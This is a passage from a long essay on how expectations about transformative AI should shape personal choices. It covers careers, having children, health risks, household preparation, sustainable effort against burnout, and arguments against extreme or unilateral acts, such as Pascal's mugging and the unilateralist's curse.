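Both findings can be true. Suppose 30 of every 100 new graduates would normally enter exposed occupations, and 19% fewer now do. That is about six people. If all six find other work, unemployment will not rise, though they may still be worse off. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve estimate that 42% of recent graduates are underemployed, meaning their jobs don't usually require a degree. But the share was about that high long before generative AI.

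It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, and that some of the trends began before people used generative AI widely. Remote work is another possible cause, because it makes junior staff harder to train (*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, 2026). Fairlie and Wu found some evidence linking graduate unemployment in 2026 to occupations suited to remote work. But the gap in the payroll data remains after controlling for remote work, and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them.

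*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of AI. It looks at firms that adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, earlier than others because of when their contracts were due for review. These firms' hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while their hiring of experienced engineers didn't change. By contrast, NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports on a study of more than 21,000 firms, in which those that invested most in AI increased their entry-level staff by 12% over two years. Firms that can afford a lot of AI may have been growing anyway, so the Copilot study is better evidence about cause, though it covers only technical jobs.

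None of this is a good argument for skipping a degree. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found that the decline in exposed occupations fell on young workers without degrees, while the number of graduates in those occupations rose. Those graduates also became slightly more likely to be unemployed. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* shows that unemployment has risen over the past three years for young people with and without degrees. In Marketplace's *The tough job market for new college grads* (2025), the economist David Deming said a degree is still "a very good investment" for most young people considering one, but no longer a guarantee.

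The data are more useful for deciding what to study. Rembert reports in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* that undergraduate enrolment in computer science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, while total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%. Avoiding computer science is also risky, because someone who enrols now will graduate in about 2030, when there may be fewer junior jobs but also fewer people competing for them.

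### Should someone change jobs?

Benjamin Todd described three scenarios for career planning, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, in a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours. He doesn't think everyone should plan for the earliest date, because people at different career stages have very different amounts of influence.

Suppose ten years of experience would make a new graduate five times as effective. On Ord's curve, she has a 57% chance of being able to use that experience before transformative AI arrives, so gaining it is worth 5 × 0.57, or about 2.9 times what she could do now. She should therefore mostly build skills, unless she puts the chance of arrival within ten years above 80%. A senior official might become only a tenth more effective in ten years. For her, the same calculation gives 1.1 × 0.57, or about 0.6 times what she could do now, so she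 should use the position she already has.

For people who simply want to earn a living, it matters how much of their job AI can do. Todd argues that partial automation often raises wages and employment before full automation destroys them. He says American radiologists spend about a third of their time analysing images. If AI let them do that twice as fast, they would save a sixth of their time and could handle 20% more work. Each radiologist would then be more useful to a hospital, and Todd notes that employment of radiologists has risen. Cash machines halved the staff a bank branch needed, but banks opened more branches and employed more tellers for twenty years, until customers began banking on their phones.

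Todd also thinks it makes little sense for a student who could become a consultant to train as a plumber. Suppose consultants earn 100 a year and plumbers 60, and that consultants' pay falls by 3% a year while plumbers' pay rises by 3%. Plumbers' annual pay would overtake consultants' after about eight and a half years, but their total earnings would take about seventeen years to catch up. He suggests looking first for office work that is hard for AI, such as management or work that depends on social skills. For someone who was already undecided between college and a trade, he thinks AI strengthens the case for the trade.

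Picking a safe occupation far in advance is hard. In the forum discussion *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a young Indian doctor gave radiology as an example of a field to avoid, yet radiologists have done well so far. In 2023, Mowshowitz recommended learning to code. Employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has since fallen to about 20% below its late-2022 peak, according to figures in *The Capability Transfer*.

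The same doctor had also ruled out specialist training that would take more than ten years. If one doctor trains for four years and a specialist trains for ten, and both plan to retire in 44 years, they would work for 40 and 34 years without AI. The specialist would need to earn about 18% more a year to earn the same total. On Ord's curve, they would work for an average of 15.5 and 11.4 years before transformative AI arrived, so the specialist would need to earn about 37% more a year. Long training can still be worthwhile, but it has to offer a larger reward.

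People who already have a job should be slow to give it up. The payroll data suggest that firms have mostly hired fewer young people, not dismissed more of them, so a young programmer who resigns to retrain may struggle to get hired again. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found employment growing among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice and mentoring. A first job that teaches this kind of knowledge may therefore be a better choice than one that pays slightly more.

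### Should people still have children?

Mowshowitz thinks people should still have children, because children make their parents' lives and the world better even if the world later ends. He would rather exist for a short time than never exist. He also thinks parenthood gives people hope and something to protect. He would consider different advice only for a few people unusually well placed to reduce the danger from AI.

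The Indian doctor intends to have children even though he thinks they may not live past childhood, because he believes even a short life can be worth living. He also expects any catastrophe to be quick and largely painless, and he would reconsider if living standards were visibly falling with no hope of recovery. His argument is much weaker if AI might leave people alive but destitute or oppressed for decades.

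Some philosophers object to having children even in good times. David Benatar argues that life's pains harm people who exist, while people who never exist don't miss its pleasures. Those who reject his view still have to ask how much AI raises the risk that a child will have a terrible life, and nobody has a reliable estimate. This risk should matter most to people who expect a long period of misery and were already unsure about becoming parents.

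In *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, John-Clark Levin advises women not to rush into having children. He expects having a child in one's forties to be about as routine in the 2030s as having one in one's thirties is today. He gives no evidence for this, and a woman who relies on it could lose the chance to have a child.

Fertility falls with age largely because eggs age. IVF can get around many other fertility problems, but it cannot reverse the ageing of eggs, so women in their forties often have much more success with a younger donor's eggs. Researchers have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells in a laboratory. A human version would need careful trials, and it would take years to find out whether the children were healthy.

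Suppose a woman of 32 would have a 90% chance of having a child if she started trying now. If she waited until 42, her chance would be 50% with today's medicine and 90% if Levin is right. Ord's curve gives a 43% chance that transformative AI will arrive in those ten years. If half of those cases brought her a safe and affordable treatment in time, her chance of having a child after waiting would be

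0.785 × 50% + 0.215 × 90% = 59%

With the probabilities fitted to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, it would be 53%. Fertility medicine could also improve without transformative AI. But even with a 50% chance that the treatment would be ready, waiting would lower her chance of having a child from 90% to 70%.

Levin is right that fear of infertility can push women into settling for the wrong partner, and avoiding that may be worth some delay. But a woman should judge how long to wait by what medicine can do now. Waiting a few years usually reduces the chance of having a child much less at 27 than at 37. Freezing eggs can preserve some of that chance, especially for younger women, but it is expensive and doesn't guarantee a child.

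Some people have made changes that are easier to undo because they expect to have less time. One person in the forum discussion asked out their crushes, and another got back together with a partner of about ten years. People whose attempts went badly may have been less likely to post about them, but an awkward conversation does little harm.

### Does a shorter or longer future change which health risks are worth taking?

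Levin argues that people should take fewer risks now, because AI may help them live far longer than they expect. A 35-year-old who dies on a motorcycle might lose several times the 45 years she thought she was risking. He notes that accidents, suicide and homicide account for about 58% of the risk of death among Americans aged 15 to 44.

Someone who expects a catastrophe may reach the opposite conclusion. One person in the *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?* discussion had stopped caring about the risk of dying from Covid or in a car crash. The table shows how much such views should matter to a 35-year-old. It assumes that a catastrophe would kill her in 15 years, that a normal life would last another 45, and that better medicine would give her another 150. The last column shows how much life she would lose, on average, from a hobby with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing her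 each year.

| Her view | Catastrophe | Normal life | Long life | Average years left | Days lost per year of the hobby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 0% | 100% | 0% | 45 | 16 |
| Hopeful | 20% | 60% | 20% | 60 | 22 |
| Gloomy | 50% | 40% | 10% | 41 | 15 |
| Very gloomy | 80% | 20% | 0% | 21 | 8 |

The hopeful and gloomy views change the expected years of life lost to the hobby surprisingly little, because the chance of a very long life offsets much of the chance of an early death. Even on the very gloomy view, the expected loss falls only by about half. That could justify accepting somewhat more risk for something she loves, but not driving without a seat belt. A serious injury would also affect her immediately, whatever happened with AI later.

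Many healthy habits help quickly too. The person who had stopped worrying about cars had also given up on long-term health routines, but found that eating too much unhealthy food wasn't worth it because it made them feel bad. Persistent dread about AI is also a health problem, and someone who cannot sleep or has thoughts of suicide should get help now.

Leaving an illness untreated in the hope that AI will cure it is a bad gamble. Suppose treatment now would give someone a 90% chance of survival, and waiting five years would reduce that to 50% if no cure arrived. Even if the cure always worked, waiting would make sense only if the cure had at least an 80% chance of arriving within those five years. Ord's curve gives only a 21% chance that transformative AI will arrive by then, and doctors would still have to test the cure and make it available. Expecting a catastrophe is no reason to wait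 either, because the patient would be ill in the meantime.

Waiting makes more sense when the condition is stable and the treatment is dangerous. Levin thinks patients should treat a doctor's "never" as "not for 5–20 years", and should often put staying alive ahead of risky attempts at a cure. His dates are guesses, but the advice about risk doesn't depend on them. Someone who can live well with an injury has good reason to refuse an experimental operation that might kill her, since a safer one may be developed. She might also reasonably postpone a painful procedure whose main benefits are twenty years away.

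### What can a household prepare for?

Norman proposes a week of effort and a few hundred pounds, which can cover much of what a household can prepare for. Besides food, water and a torch, it could keep a battery radio for power cuts, cash in case card payments fail, and well-fitting masks for a pandemic. People who take regular medicine can ask their doctor or pharmacist how much they may keep in reserve.

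Levin also recommends copying irreplaceable files, such as family photographs, to drives kept offline. If a drive costs 60 and losing the photographs would be as bad as losing 2,000, the copy is worth making when the chance of needing it is above 3%. The chance of theft or ordinary disk failure over several years could easily be higher than that, so the advice would be sound even without AI.

Beyond this point, further preparation brings much smaller benefits. The first few days of water could save a life in many emergencies, while a third month of food would help only in a few. A household that keeps buying also has to predict the disaster more precisely, because the right supplies for a pandemic differ from those for a war.

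No household can protect itself from extinction, store enough to replace a working economy for years, or prepare in detail for a world that nobody can yet describe. Once people have the basic supplies, they would usually do better to spend their spare time on friends, neighbours and useful skills.

### Which choices depend on the timeline?

Many personal choices would be the same under Ord's forecast and the expert panel's much later one. The forecasts matter most when a choice's benefits come late and the person has a good alternative with earlier benefits.

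| Choice | How much the timeline matters | A good reason to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a serious illness | Hardly at all | A better treatment has passed its trials |
| Basic supplies and offline copies | Hardly at all | The household's needs change |
| Finishing a degree with two years left | Little | Employers stop paying more for graduates |
| When to have children | Little, unless a treatment is close | Doctors can reliably extend fertility |
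| Choosing a subject or first occupation | Moderately | Hiring changes for several years, not just one |
| Starting ten years of training | A great deal | A shorter route offers similar rewards |
| Painful treatment with distant benefits | A great deal | The condition starts getting worse |

People can often divide a choice that depends on how soon the world changes into smaller ones. Someone starting a long course can decide each year whether to continue, comparing only the time and money the rest of the course would take with the benefits of continuing. Some universities award a lesser qualification to students who leave partway through, which makes starting less risky.

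## How much should someone give up to influence the outcome?

Someone who wants AI to turn out well for everyone should usually give time and money at a rate they could keep up for ten years or more. Working to exhaustion makes sense only for people who are nearly certain that the decisive period will end within about two years, or who can work that hard with little risk of breaking down. The stakes are much larger than in any decision about savings or supplies, but nobody knows when the decisive period will come or which work will help.

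### Why might someone make an unusual effort?

Suppose one person's career lowered the risk of human extinction by one in ten million. With about eight billion people alive, that would save 800 lives on average, without counting anyone born later. The one-in-ten-million figure is invented, and nobody could measure so small an effect, but the example shows why ordinary effort can seem too little.

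An extra person also matters more while few others are doing the work. In his essay for Forethought, Ord puts the number of people working on AI governance in the hundreds.

The chance to help may not last, either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI able to speed up research could force people to make many important, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. William MacAskill, who co-wrote the paper, told 80,000 Hours that if the technology of the past hundred years had arrived in ten, and people had thought no faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day. He thinks people could leave many, but not all, of the resulting problems to superintelligent AI that shared human goals.

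Taken to its limit, this reasoning makes almost everything an emergency. Nearly five million children under five die each year, mostly from causes that medicine can prevent or treat. People slaughter tens of billions of farmed animals a year, many of them after miserable lives. AI might kill everyone. Most people would drop their plans to pull a drowning child out of a pond, so on this view an evening at the cinema is hard to justify while any of these problems continues.

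A death is no less bad because it happens far away. But someone rescuing a drowning child from a pond knows what to do and will be finished in minutes. Nobody can drop everything for every cause at once, and all of these causes will probably still need people next year.

Urgent messages can also spread for reasons unrelated to their truth. In the comments on *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Salamon suggests that people pass on such messages partly because they are asked to, and that they judge claims less carefully when they feel rushed. She advises treating a demand for one specific action almost as warily as a request for money. Such demands do deserve closer scrutiny, but their presence doesn't show that a particular alarm is false.

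### Is this an unusually influential time?

Someone who cares about the distant future might do more good by saving resources for later. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) asked whether people today are among the most influential who will ever live. He measured influence by how much good someone can expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it. Investing includes putting money in the market and recruiting more people who want to help. At 5% a year after inflation, money grows 17,000-fold in two hundred years, so spending it now makes sense only if today's opportunities are unusually good.

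MacAskill's first argument starts from the number of people still to come. If there will be a trillion trillion of them, then before looking at any evidence, the chance that any given person alive today is among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance is one in a hundred million. Raising that to 10% would take evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. For a randomised trial result that just reaches the usual standard of significance, that ratio is about three. MacAskill concluded that people who think they are living at the decisive moment have more likely made a mistake.

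MacAskill's second argument is that later generations will know more. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves and accepted slavery as natural, so we should wish he had passed his money on to us. People in the future may wish the same of us. MacAskill accepted that the present is unusual because the economy is growing fast and because everyone still lives on one planet, where one person can reach almost anyone else. But both may remain true for centuries, so they are weak reasons to favour this decade over a later one.

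Mogensen (2022) replies in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that the starting probability is tiny because of how MacAskill worded the claim. MacAskill assumed that humanity would survive to fill the galaxy, but people who call this the decisive time usually do so because they think humanity might not survive.

Suppose a raffle has either 10 tickets or 1,000, with equal probability. Someone who holds one ticket has about a 5% chance of winning, and most of that chance comes from the possibility that the raffle is small. Dividing 1 by the average number of tickets, 505, would give only about 0.2%. Similarly, if there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the chance of being among the million most influential people from now on is at least 1 in 77,000. That is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's lower figure.

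Mogensen also finds the line between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts time used to recruit altruists as investment, but he seems to count lasting changes to a society's values as spending. If any use of resources to benefit the distant future counted as investing, so would every attempt to protect that future, and advice to invest would no longer help anyone choose among those attempts.

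MacAskill has since moved closer to his critics' view. In 2025, he told 80,000 Hours that people who reasoned from trends and mechanisms had predicted Covid-19, solar power and AI better than people who reasoned from how rare such changes are. He also pointed out that AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He compared the two methods informally and wished he had kept a proper record.

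An individual only has to judge whether her resources would help more now or later in her own life, which she can do without settling this debate. Money growing at 5% a year would be worth 1.8 times as much by 2038, but Ord gives a 50% chance that transformative AI will have arrived by then. If the money could help only before such AI arrived, waiting until 2038 would multiply its expected value by 0.9. That is so close to 1 that her decision should depend on other considerations. The work is more neglected now, but she may know better later what is worth funding.

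### How should someone live during a long emergency?

In *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*, Salamon's first principle is that people should give up less of normal life the longer an emergency lasts. For a while, they can get more done by skipping meals, sleep, exercise and leisure, by running up debts, or by calling in favours from friends. She calls this borrowing from the future. A person feels the effects of lost sleep within days, but may take years to notice the harm from neglecting her friends.

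Her second principle is that people should give up less when they do not know what would solve the problem. In her example, long hours in a mind-numbing job may be worthwhile for someone who will lose her home unless she pays the mortgage, because she knows that money will save it. Someone who does not know what will help has no such reason to run down her health, skills or friendships.

Suppose a software engineer wants to reduce the risk from AI. If she knew that the danger would last two years and that one safety test would prevent a disaster, she should put off almost everything else until the test was ready. If she knew the danger would last thirty years, she would have to work at a pace she could keep up for a career, even with a perfect plan.

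Someone with two years and no reliable plan might give up some holidays, but she would still need enough rest to notice that her project was failing and move to a better one. If she had thirty years and no plan, she should live mostly as usual and become good at things that are likely to be useful. Salamon's advice about AI depends mainly on the lack of a reliable plan, so news of a shorter timeline would not be enough to overturn it.

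Salamon wants people to build capacities such as scientific and engineering skill, a habit of honesty that lets others trust their word, and experience finishing group projects. Alarm can even help with this, much as some people who come close to death drop empty obligations and begin doing what they care about. She suggests judging a person's response by its effects. People helped by alarm exercise, study and try new things, while people who are sacrificing their future capacity to do more now may live on stimulants and have no time to read a textbook.

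Her own experience suggests that the effort may last longer than expected. In 2009, she told herself she would need to work hard for only five or perhaps ten years, because others would then take over most of the work. Thirteen years later, she still thought her contribution mattered. In about 2016, she put off trying for a child because she expected AI soon, and she later had a kind of depression that she attributes partly to that decision. Her case alone cannot show how common such problems are. When a reader asked how many people had lost their hobbies or intellectual interests through this kind of work, she could name five and guessed there were about twenty more.

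Sarah, who writes the blog Longer Ramblings, recommends working as though time were short but not living that way. She worries that people who expect the world to change within two years will make impulsive choices and start to pity anyone with a ten-year plan. She admits her approach involves some denial, but she wants to be fully happy for a friend who gets engaged.

### What do Salamon's critics say?

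A commenter who posts as Buck thinks that high levels of burnout may be acceptable. He argues that some people are worth hiring only if they can work obsessively for 60 hours a week. Such people might do the most good by trying, even if they burned out and left the field permanently, particularly if many others will join it later. Salamon replied that staff become more useful with experience, that a shortage of managers limits many projects, and that overworked people are worse at noticing when a task no longer makes sense. Another commenter suggested first looking for a job that one can enjoy for 60 hours a week.

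Rob Bensinger agreed with much of the post but thought many readers needed the opposite advice, because they asked too little of themselves and were less fragile than they feared. He also objected to treating AI risk and ordinary life as separate subjects. A parent who saves for a child's education has the same reason to care whether the child will live long enough to use it.

Others doubted that free time builds much capacity. Ben Pace pointed out that people spend a good deal of it texting friends and watching videos. The commenter steven0461 asked how an hour repairing motorcycles could do more good than an hour thinking about AI risk.

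Salamon gives no evidence that hobbies make people better at reducing AI risk, and anyone could excuse unlimited leisure by calling it capacity-building, so the challenge is fair. But whether a hobby is worth the time also depends on how much someone has already worked. The tenth hour a person spends on AI risk in a week may well be worth more than an hour with a motorcycle, while the sixtieth may achieve very little.

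### Do longer hours produce more?

The economist John Pencavel reanalysed records of British munitions workers, mostly women, from the First World War. Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week and more slowly after that. Workers produced little more in a 70-hour week than in a 56-hour week.

Tired people also make more mistakes. In a 2004 trial by Landrigan and colleagues, junior doctors in intensive care made 36% more serious errors on a schedule with shifts of at least 24 hours than on one with shorter shifts. From a survey of health workers in Taiwan, Lin and colleagues (2021) estimated that the risk of burnout was twice as high above 60 hours a week as at 40. The World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization estimate that people who work at least 55 hours a week have a 35% higher risk of stroke than those who work 35 to 40.

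These findings apply only partly to research or policy work. Filling shells is repetitive and physical, and the munitions workers had little choice about their hours. The doctors' work depended more on judgement, but they were missing whole nights of sleep. A survey cannot show that long hours caused the burnout, since understaffing may cause both. Each hour beyond about 50 a week probably adds less than the one before, but no study identifies the limit for a particular person.

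Burnout has causes other than long hours. Pace blames pressure, too little support and a lack of control over the work. *Escaping the anxiety trap* advises people to learn their own limits and to tell colleagues explicitly what will not get done. *Advice to a new EA org employee* warns that an ambitious organisation with short timelines is not trying to protect its staff from burnout, so they must decide how far to protect themselves.

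### A sprint or a steady pace?

Suppose one person does 30% more work each year than she can sustain and has to stop for good after two years. Another works at a steady pace for ten years. The table counts a year at the steady pace as 1 and includes only work done before transformative AI arrives.

| Transformative AI arrives | 30% more for two years | Steady pace for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| After 2 years | 2.6 | 2.0 |
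| After 5 years | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| After 10 years or later | 2.6 | 10.0 |
| Average on Ord's curve | 2.6 | 7.9 |

The sprint achieves more only if transformative AI arrives within about two years and seven months, which has roughly an 8% chance on Ord's curve. Someone who thought it would arrive either in exactly two years or after more than ten would have to be over 92% sure of two years to prefer the sprint. Work done now may be more valuable because fewer people are doing it, but work in the first two years would have to be about ten times as valuable as later work for the sprint to achieve as much.

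Buck's argument is stronger if burnout is a risk rather than a certainty. If the harder worker might keep up her pace for all ten years, trying is worthwhile as long as the chance that she will have to stop after two years is below about 31%. That threshold falls to about 17% if her longer hours produce only 15% more work. If she burns out but can return at the steady pace, she has to recover within about seven months to come out ahead.

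The example leaves out anything the steady worker learns, and including it would widen her lead. It also covers only the benefit to others. The person who burns out loses some of her health and perhaps her career, and those losses matter even if her work helped.

### Can trying harder do harm?

More work does more good only if the work helps. *A simple argument for trying less hard*, a post from June 2026, lists ways in which work on AI risk could backfire. Regulation might concentrate power, activists might turn people against their cause, and safety research might speed up AI development. According to the post, people who push very hard towards a goal distort the evidence to justify it and leave themselves less room to reconsider, so they should push less hard, other things being equal.

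The post quotes Karnofsky, who thinks the odds that such work helps are worse than 51 to 49. Even at 51 to 49, if the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, the average net benefit is only 2% of the possible benefit. The career that might have saved 800 lives would then save 16 on average.

When someone's work is almost as likely to do harm as good, better judgement is worth more than longer hours. If the possible harm and good are equal in size, raising the chance of helping from 51% to 52% would double the average benefit, while working 30% more would raise it by only 30%. If the longer hours lowered the chance of helping to 50.5%, the average benefit would fall by 35%.

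Nobody knows how much working hard distorts judgement. *A simple argument for trying less hard* cites no study that measures the effect, and its author does not claim to know how much less anyone should work. One reader replied that questioning one's own plans is also a way of trying hard, so the real danger is rushing in a direction chosen beforehand. The author admitted being unhappy with the framing. The reader's version is easier to act on, because someone can work hard and still ask an outside critic every few months whether the project should continue.

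### Vigilance, and a balance of fast and slow work

Karnofsky calls for vigilance partly because it is unclear what would help. He asked readers to take whatever steps seem helpful on most views and otherwise to prepare to act later, for example by meeting other interested people and moving their careers in a relevant direction when they had the chance. He also invited them to fill in a form about their skills so that organisations could find them when a suitable job came up.

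He gave this advice in 2021, when he thought there was a little more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. On Ord's curve, the chance is 43%. Waiting is worse when less time may be left, so someone who followed the advice in 2021 should now ask whether she has learned enough to act. If she has, staying vigilant is no longer a good reason to put off acting.

Whether someone should do more urgent or slow work depends partly on what others are doing. If Ord is right that the wider world hedges too little against early transformation, a civil servant who asks how her department would cope if transformative AI arrived in 2028 could be doing useful work that few others are doing. Ord also suspects that specialists neglect projects that take five years or more. If so, a specialist who has spent three years writing urgent briefings might contribute more by training students or founding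 a research field.

Ord suggests that specialists who expect a longer wait should also spend less time on daily AI news and be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever now runs companies and governments. He stresses that this doesn't justify slacking off, because nobody knows how long the wait will be. *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help* compares the effort to a long war that people must sustain while still living good lives. A commenter asked whether this means nobody should prepare for the earliest dates. Some people should, but not all of them need to do it for decades, and they will do it better if they aren't constantly panicking.

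### What can an ordinary person do?

Most people can contribute without doing anything as drastic as going on a hunger strike or breaking the law. Informing themselves requires the least sacrifice. Reading careful reports for a few hours a month is enough to follow the main disagreements, and it makes every later step less likely to be a mistake.

Voting and writing to a representative about a particular bill take little time. A letter that explains how the bill would affect the writer's own work is likely to be more useful than one that expresses general alarm. How people deal with others also matters. *A simple argument for trying less hard* also quotes Karnofsky as saying that someone doing good safety work could cause net harm just by annoying the wrong person.

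Giving money costs more but is easy to adjust. Members of Giving What We Can typically pledge 10% of their income, and someone unsure could start with 1% and raise it after a year. A donor who changes her mind about which work helps can also redirect her money without retraining. Before giving, she should ask what the organisation would do with the extra money, since some have more funding than they can use well.

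Changing jobs requires the largest sacrifice, and its value depends on who would otherwise have been hired. Suppose a job pays 80,000 a year and the person hired would achieve 10% more than the next-best applicant. If the organisation could hire equally good people with more money, she could add as much by staying in her current job and donating 8,000 a year, a tenth of the salary. If she would achieve twice as much as the next-best applicant, she would have to donate 80,000 a year to match that, so she should probably take the job. Few people can judge this from outside the organisation, but they can apply before resigning and ask the employer how hard the job would be to fill without them.

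## Could the stakes justify extreme acts?

The stakes could justify an extreme act in principle, but only for someone with good evidence that it would help. Hardly anyone who has taken drastic action over AI has had such evidence. Giving up one's own job or money is the easiest extreme act to defend. Violence against people is wrong, and it would probably also increase the danger.

The argument for extreme acts has three premises:

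1. Human extinction would be an immense loss.
2. A particular act, such as blockading an AI company, would make extinction slightly less likely.
3. People should do whatever achieves the most good on average.

Someone who accepts all three premises can justify almost any sacrifice or broken rule. Even an act that lowered the risk by one in ten million would save 800 lives on average, which far outweighs what one person could lose by going to prison. Few people would dispute the first premise, but the other two are much weaker.

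### Do tiny probabilities count?

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. The mugger claims to have magic powers and offers Blaise Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for his wallet, which Pascal values at one happy day. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will deliver. The offer is therefore worth 100 happy days on average, and Pascal, who always maximises expected value, hands over the wallet. If Pascal had been more doubtful, the mugger could have promised more.

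Philosophers call this way of choosing fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines it as the view that any chance, however tiny, of a large enough prize is better than a modest good that is certain. Anyone who maximises expected value must accept this if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be. Some philosophers avoid it by ignoring very small probabilities, and many economists do so by capping how much any outcome can count.

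Avoiding fanaticism has difficulties of its own, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show with another story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works 99.9% of the time. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and makes the ticket only 0.1% less likely to work. Each swap looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the man's chance of living another day is less than one in 10²¹, and he dies that night. To avoid this result, he must either refuse a vastly larger prize at some point because of a tiny extra risk, or deny that a series of improvements leaves him better off.

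Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he finds the alternatives worse. If value had an upper limit, the worth of adding good lives today would depend on how many good lives there had already been, so a choice about charity could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. He also distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence wrong one time in a hundred as on evidence wrong one time in a million. *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes a middle position from the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who thinks a person's preferences can reasonably leave such gambles undecided.

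Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* illustrates where fanaticism could lead someone who worries about extinction. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that buying him a £2 pint will save humanity from a plague. The descendant thinks the chance of this is one in a quadrillion, but ten quadrillion people might live in the future, so buying the pint saves ten lives on average. The stranger then points out that every action has some minute chance of causing or preventing extinction. Someone who reasons this way would have to consider the fate of humanity even when choosing a grocery shop, and might one day calculate that they should commit murder.

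The descendant protests that he can invent an equally frightening story about the other shop. The stranger replies, correctly, that the two risks are unlikely to be exactly equal. But nobody can tell which is larger, so even a fanatic couldn't use the calculation to choose a shop.

The case for reducing the risk from AI does not depend on probabilities like these. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 38% to 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But the chance that one person's act will make the difference is tiny. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares this to voting, which few people consider a case of Pascal's mugging. Suppose a vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would make each of 100 million people 500 better off. The vote is then worth 5,000 to them in total, on average,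 so it is sensible to cast it.

Small probabilities are therefore a poor reason to dismiss the argument for extreme acts. But unlike a voter, who knows her vote will count for the candidate she chose, someone planning an extreme act may not know which side it will help.

### Could the act make things worse?

High stakes magnify harm as much as benefit. Suppose a disruptive protest has a 1 in 500 chance of winning a law that lowers the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. It also has a 1 in 100 chance of discrediting the law's supporters, which would raise the risk by 0.3 percentage points. With about 8 billion people alive, a protester who considers only the first possibility would expect to save 160,000 lives on average. If she counted both, she would expect a net loss of 80,000 lives. These numbers are made up, but nobody has reliable ones.

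When many people can each act alone, one of them can cause harm even if they all mean well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want the best for everyone and independently estimate the value of an act. Some estimates will be too high and others too low. If each person acts whenever her own estimate is above zero, the most optimistic member's estimate determines whether the act happens.

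Suppose an act would do harm, with a true value of −1, and people's errors in estimating that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the act worthwhile. The chance that at least one of *N* people will go ahead is 1 − 0.84^*N*.

| People able to act | Chance that someone does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

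Thousands of people are deeply worried about AI, so someone is almost bound to overestimate the value of almost any drastic act. The model somewhat exaggerates this risk because it assumes that people's errors are independent, when people who read the same forums tend to make the same mistakes. But shared mistakes also mean that approval from a few friends is little reassurance that a plan is good.

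In a version of the model where acts are as likely to be good as bad, one of four people able to act should do so only if she estimates the act's value at 1 or more, which is as large as a typical error. Few people could do this calculation, so Bostrom and colleagues suggest simpler rules. People can share their reasoning, hold a vote, follow existing laws, or act only if they think most of the others would approve. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they had agreed on safety guidelines. The paper's slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought", since people can follow any of these rules without changing their minds.

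The obvious objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them would presumably have kept them secret. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their advice, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its case on that concession. But Bostrom's group also argues that people may remember successful dissenters better than harmful ones, and that the relevant vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted the papers published. Ellsberg also left the final decision to others, since readers could judge the documents for themselves, whereas someone who sabotages a laboratory gives nobody else that choice.

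Critics of AI companies have a particular reason to take the unilateralist's curse seriously. If ten companies could build a dangerous system and nine decided against it, the most optimistic one could still build it. A critic who objects to that should be wary of taking extreme action on her own judgment, because she too would be imposing a risk on everyone else.

### Are some acts wrong even if they would help?

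Most people think a surgeon must not kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. On this view, each of us has a duty not to harm others, and good consequences elsewhere don't cancel it. The third premise excludes such a duty.

Some philosophers who accept duties of this kind allow an exception when causing harm is the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But an attack with a one in ten million chance of helping would almost certainly make its victim suffer for nothing. The right to defend oneself and others is similarly limited to the force needed to stop an immediate attack.

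People who judge acts only by their consequences also have reason to respect ordinary moral limits. Bostrom and colleagues explain that rule consequentialists ask which rules would have the best results if people generally accepted them. A rule that let people harm others whenever they were sure the world was at stake would apply to everyone who felt sure, including people as mistaken as Camping's followers. Someone convinced that slower AI progress would cause millions of patients to die could use the same rule to justify harming AI's critics.

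Breaking rules also destroys trust. An agreement to slow AI development would require rival companies and governments to believe one another's promises, and they would have little reason to believe anyone known to break a promise whenever the expected benefits outweigh the harms.

### What have people given up themselves?

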